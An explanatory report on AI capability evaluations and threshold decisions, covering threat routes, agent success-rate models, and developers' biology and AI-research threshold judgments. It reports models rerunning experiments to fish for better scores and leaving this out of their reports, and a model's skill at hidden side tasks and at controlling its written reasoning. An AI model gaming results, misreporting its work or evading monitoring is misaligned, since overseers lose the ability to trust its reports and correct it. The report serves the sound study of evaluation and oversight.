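| A person does one step, the weakest if there is one | 63% | 26% |
| Five independent, checkable attempts per step | 23% | 99.9% |
| Five attempts, but failures tend to repeat | 10% | 69% |

The uneven model is much less likely than the other model to succeed alone, but much more likely to succeed with a partner who can do the step it does badly. Testing the models alone would therefore rank them in the wrong order for an attacker who can do that step.

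The last row uses Nguyen and Fithian's formula for repeated failures, again with an illustrative correlation of 0.5. If every failure repeated exactly, extra attempts wouldn't help and the uneven model would stay at 3%. Failures in METR's data tend to repeat, so 23% is probably too high.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker has many targets. If the model has a 3.2% chance of success against each of 50 targets, and the results are independent, its chance of at least one success is about 80%. The chance of at least one success could be this high even if the model always fails against most of the targets, because the attacker needs only one success.

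### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler account of long tasks. It uses the same exponential curve that Holmes and Schmitt later fitted to Project Euler problems, with a constant chance of failure in each minute of human working time:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate. To succeed 99% of the time, the agent would need tasks about a seventieth as long as its half-life.

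Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The ten-step example also has this structure, but its risk of failure is concentrated in one step. This difference matters when an attacker can get help. Under the half-life model, a 3.2% success rate on a task with ten equally long steps means that the AI passes each step about 71% of the time. A person who does one of those steps raises the chance of success only to 4.5%. In the ten-step example, a person who does the step the AI usually fails raises it to 63%. An evaluator who knows only the overall success rate can't tell these cases apart.

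In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which one can write as

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate appears to decline as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6. At that value, an agent has about a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under the half-life model. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, it has a 74% chance instead of 84%. An evaluator who used the half-life model to rule out an agent completing a very long harmful task could therefore underestimate the danger.

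*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve doesn't establish that failure becomes less likely within a task. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but high on some tasks and low on others. As tasks get longer, the agent's successes come increasingly from the tasks with low rates, so the average curve flattens.

Repeated runs can help separate these explanations, because a model will fail some tasks consistently if the tasks themselves differ. Zhao found no evidence of a declining failure rate within tasks in METR's repeated runs. For five leading models in an older set of results, the evidence pointed against a constant or declining rate, though it depended on assumptions the data can't verify. To assess a particular threat, the evaluator has to examine its steps rather than rely on the average curve.

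### Which threats a single weakness blocks

Irregular notes that attackers can usually carry out a threat through several combinations of capabilities. Suppose one route to a harm requires abilities P, Q and R, and another requires P and S. A model that has every ability except Q can't complete the first route alone, but it can complete the second. It can also complete the first with help from a person who can supply Q.

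A weakness therefore blocks a threat only if every workable route requires the weak step and nobody and nothing else available can do it. This gives different answers for the same model in different situations:

| Situation | Effect of the weakness |
|---|---|
| The model acts alone, every route needs the step, and it fails every time | Blocks the threat |
| The attacker can't do the step or find help with it | Blocks the threat for that attacker |
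| The attacker or a colleague can do the step | No protection |
| A tool can do the step | No protection |
| Another route avoids the step | No protection |
| The model sometimes succeeds, and the attacker can check and retry | Delays the attacker |
| The model sometimes succeeds, but a failed attempt alerts the defenders | Reduces the chance of success, less so if there are many targets |

An inability argument is strongest for a model that acts alone or for an attacker with few skills and resources. It is much weaker for an expert group, which may need the model for only one difficult step. Physical requirements can still stop such a group. CSIS notes that AI may explain how to enrich uranium but can't supply the material or the equipment. Controlling the materials provides that protection whether or not the model has a weakness.

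A weakness can also stop providing protection without any change to the model, if somebody builds a tool for the step the model fails at. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will become less useful as models cross dangerous thresholds, after which developers will have to show that those capabilities won't cause unacceptable harm.

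## Threshold decisions made on mixed evidence

In 2026, developers repeatedly had to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold when it did some of the relevant work very well and some of it badly. They explain these decisions in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, so outsiders can see which results mattered most.

### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

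A threshold's wording affects which weaknesses matter. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to concern significant help to people trying to develop them, so a model with large gaps could have met it by helping enough with the rest of the work. Under the current wording, a gap in expert judgement can be enough to keep a model below CB-2. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updates to this threshold and the one for AI research.

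A model reaches the AI research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is due to AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it applied the safeguards for its "High" level in biology as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. It defined the level as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

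Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. Companies may define their own risk levels under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They should leave a safety margin for uncertainty and elicit a model's abilities at least as well as people trying to misuse it could.

Anthropic tests a version of each model without the usual safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do, but it acknowledges that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "a challenging and error-prone process". *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that since February 2026 the company has put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

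The table shows some of the resulting decisions. The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and, for GPT-6 Astra, from Park's *OpenAI’s Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. The Google DeepMind entry comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| Threshold | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Mythos 5.1 | Treated as reached |
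| Anthropic, new weapons (CB-2) | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Not reached |
| Anthropic, AI research | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Not reached |
| OpenAI High, biology and cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 | Treated as reached |
| OpenAI High, AI self-improvement | GPT-5.6 | Not reached |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | Reached |
| Google DeepMind, automating and accelerating AI research | Gemini 4 Argon | Not reached |

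Developers make threshold decisions separately for each domain, so GPT-5.6's shortcomings in AI research didn't offset its strength in cybersecurity. This means they don't have to decide how competent the model is in general. But strong and weak results also occur within a single domain, and the threshold definitions don't specify how to combine them.

### Biology: high scores and poor judgement

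Mythos 5.1 did well on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic had set a level on each test above which it would consider the result notable:

| Test | Result | Notable level |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Predicting how RNA sequences behave | Above the 90th percentile of human participants | Above the 75th percentile |
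| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |

The RNA result is strong evidence of ability. Anthropic's partner had never published the data, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers, and the 57 people in the comparison were among the strongest in the American job market for this work. The model beat the best of them in one of its eight attempts. The failure on the last test is harder to interpret, because the marking can reject valid designs and accept ones that wouldn't work. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

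The main evidence of weakness came from biology experts who worked with the model. They gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, meaning it saved them time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. They found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model tended to propose the same design however they prompted it, and it presented overly optimistic plans until someone challenged them.

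Anthropic based its CB-2 decision on four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying: a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misleading accounts of published findings, and poor technical calibration, such as plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space.

The wrong quantities are the closest thing in this case to basic errors, and they provide the least reassurance. Reviewers who knew how to question the model caught its errors more often than others did, and the well-resourced team that CB-2 concerns would probably include such people. As in the earlier ten-step example, a weakness in the model gives little protection against a group that can make up for it.

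The lack of original ideas is much more relevant, because it is part of the scarce expertise the model would have to replace. Anthropic also reports that better prompting and software reduced the weaknesses, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort. This is a better argument than an inference from failure on a simple proxy task. It doesn't depend on claim 2, that whoever can do the hard items can do the easy ones, because the reviewers looked for something close to the dangerous ability.

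The evidence for it is still thin. In one exercise, five teams with access to AI had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, which counts somewhat against its decision.

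But five teams are too few to support much of a conclusion in either direction. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three others, chance alone would produce that order one time in ten. The specialists were also not necessarily world leaders, so matching them wouldn't show that a team could replace a world leader. Anthropic adds that its reviewers used a version of the model that may have had more pronounced weaknesses than the final one, which modestly lowers Anthropic's confidence in the decision.

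The high scores could do little to change the decision. Anthropic describes the RNA test as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for the dangerous ability, so even a perfect score wouldn't have been enough to conclude that the model had reached the CB-2 threshold. That is reasonable for a single test, but it is unclear what evidence would have been enough.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this problem about the next model, Mythos 5.2. In a similar exercise, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic again found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but asks what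 higher number would have counted as crossing it.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 broader biology safeguards than its weaker models had, rather than relying on the two models' weaknesses alone. It did not declare that either had reached CB-2, and the safeguards should limit the harm if that decision was wrong.

### What a laboratory trial adds

The 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned earlier concerns the lower threshold. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly gave some novices access to AI models and others only the internet, then asked them to carry out real laboratory procedures. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

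Random assignment makes this trial better evidence about AI's effect than a high score on a written test. But few people in either group completed the tasks, so the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either.

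The result suggests that OpenAI's precaution for GPT-5 went further than the evidence required, as precautions are meant to. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-1, since the models in the trial were about a year older. It is even less relevant to CB-2, because a model that can't turn a novice into a competent technician might still give a skilled team an idea they were missing.

### Automating AI research

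Anthropic barely used test scores in its decision about AI research. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests, so it no longer ran them. Instead, it cited its staff's extensive use of Mythos 5.1 and argued that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These arguments are hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic describes the model's shortcomings only in general terms and removed many of its measurements of research speed from the public risk report. The model scored 162 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration in this score, but one score with so wide an interval is weak evidence for or against acceleration.

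An earlier decision, on Claude Opus 4.6, also depended on staff opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests. Even if all 16 had given the same answer and were a random sample, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed. People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that no test covers, but they may lack the time or skill to find out what it could do with better tools.

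Weaknesses in the model affect this threshold's two conditions very differently. To replace all the research staff, the model must be able to do every part of their work, so one serious weakness shows that it can't. The acceleration condition depends only on how much faster the work gets done, so the model can meet it even if people do the parts it does badly.

Suppose a model does a share f of the work instantly and gives no help with the rest. If the remaining work takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

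1 / (1 − f).

A model that does half the work this way doubles the pace, even if it is useless for the other half. It would meet Anthropic's criterion for acceleration without being close to replacing anyone. Examples of poor research judgement are therefore good evidence about whether a model can replace researchers, but weak evidence about whether it can accelerate their work.

Anthropic's decision on the second condition is also the more disputed one. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He therefore objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the AI research threshold. The estimate is too uncertain to settle whether the pace has doubled, so the decision depends on whether the developer must show that the model is below the threshold or someone else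 must show that it is above.

### Outside tests of research ability

METR also tested several of these models directly. In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it would have needed more hard tasks to set an upper bound on the model's abilities.

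The later evaluations were similarly cautious. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, used five tasks, and explicitly did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

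These evaluations are only a partly independent second opinion, because Anthropic supplied much of the evidence and could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of the missing ability. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a new way to improve a trained model. It compared their methods with a recently published one that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

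Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them.

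The test shows that strong results in programming and mathematics don't guarantee success at a complete research project. The misleading reports also limit how much a model can speed up research, because a person has to check its results. But the test used only one human discovery, a published method that had already succeeded. Human researchers try many ideas that fail, so a typical team with the same computing time might also have fallen short of this one. Giving the task to several human teams would show how hard it is.

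GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and both had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method, but neither model fully matched the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them.

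*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Those authors knew the problems well, though they may have preferred answers that resembled their own.

A high general score isn't enough to base the decision on either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. This result is fairly direct evidence against replacing Epoch AI's staff with these models, but it doesn't measure how much the models could help them.

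### Reassurance or a temporary margin

A weakness is good reason for reassurance if the harm requires the missing ability and evaluators have tried hard to elicit it. The model's lack of original ideas in biology nearly meets both conditions. Outside tests found a similar gap in AI research, which makes it less likely that Anthropic merely chose a convenient interpretation of its results. Ignoring such evidence would mean restricting models for test performance that may not lead to harm in practice.

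A weakness can also limit how dangerous a model is while its other abilities improve. If people still have to do half the work on a project, a model can at most double the pace, however good it becomes at the other half. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours in testing before release. That success doesn't remove a bottleneck in choosing research questions.

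But a limit of this kind can disappear quickly. In the same calculation, raising the model's share of the work has the following effect:

| Share of the work the model does | Increase in pace |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Going from 50% to 75% doubles the pace again, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Fixing the last few weaknesses could therefore matter more than all the earlier improvements. Real projects would speed up less, because experiments take computing time and people have to check the results, but the risk of a sudden change remains.

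Some gaps in ability have closed from one model to the next. On the standard version of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. Their system cards appeared eight weeks apart. Puzzle games differ from weapons development, and research judgement may improve more slowly because it is harder to check. Still, an evaluator who had relied on Sol's low score would have had little time to respond.

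One limitation Anthropic lists for its misalignment assessment is that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' failures in biology, and doubts that Anthropic's tests would reveal this in advance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If so, evaluators may be slower to notice when a model has overcome a weakness.

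METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows that a judgment of low risk can depend mainly on the limits of a model's abilities. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals of their own was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples omitted from the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

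A review like this can find gaps in an argument and check it against private evidence, but doesn't measure the risk itself. METR's reason for agreeing also becomes weaker as models improve. In tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at carrying out hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

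A developer that relies on a weakness therefore has to test for it again in every new model, and whenever better tools might make up for the weakness. The developer could also decide in advance how much improvement would change its decision. For CB-2, Anthropic could specify how often experts would have to judge the model's ideas both new and workable. This would answer Mowshowitz's question about what result would trigger the threshold, and make it harder to explain away a surprisingly strong result afterwards.
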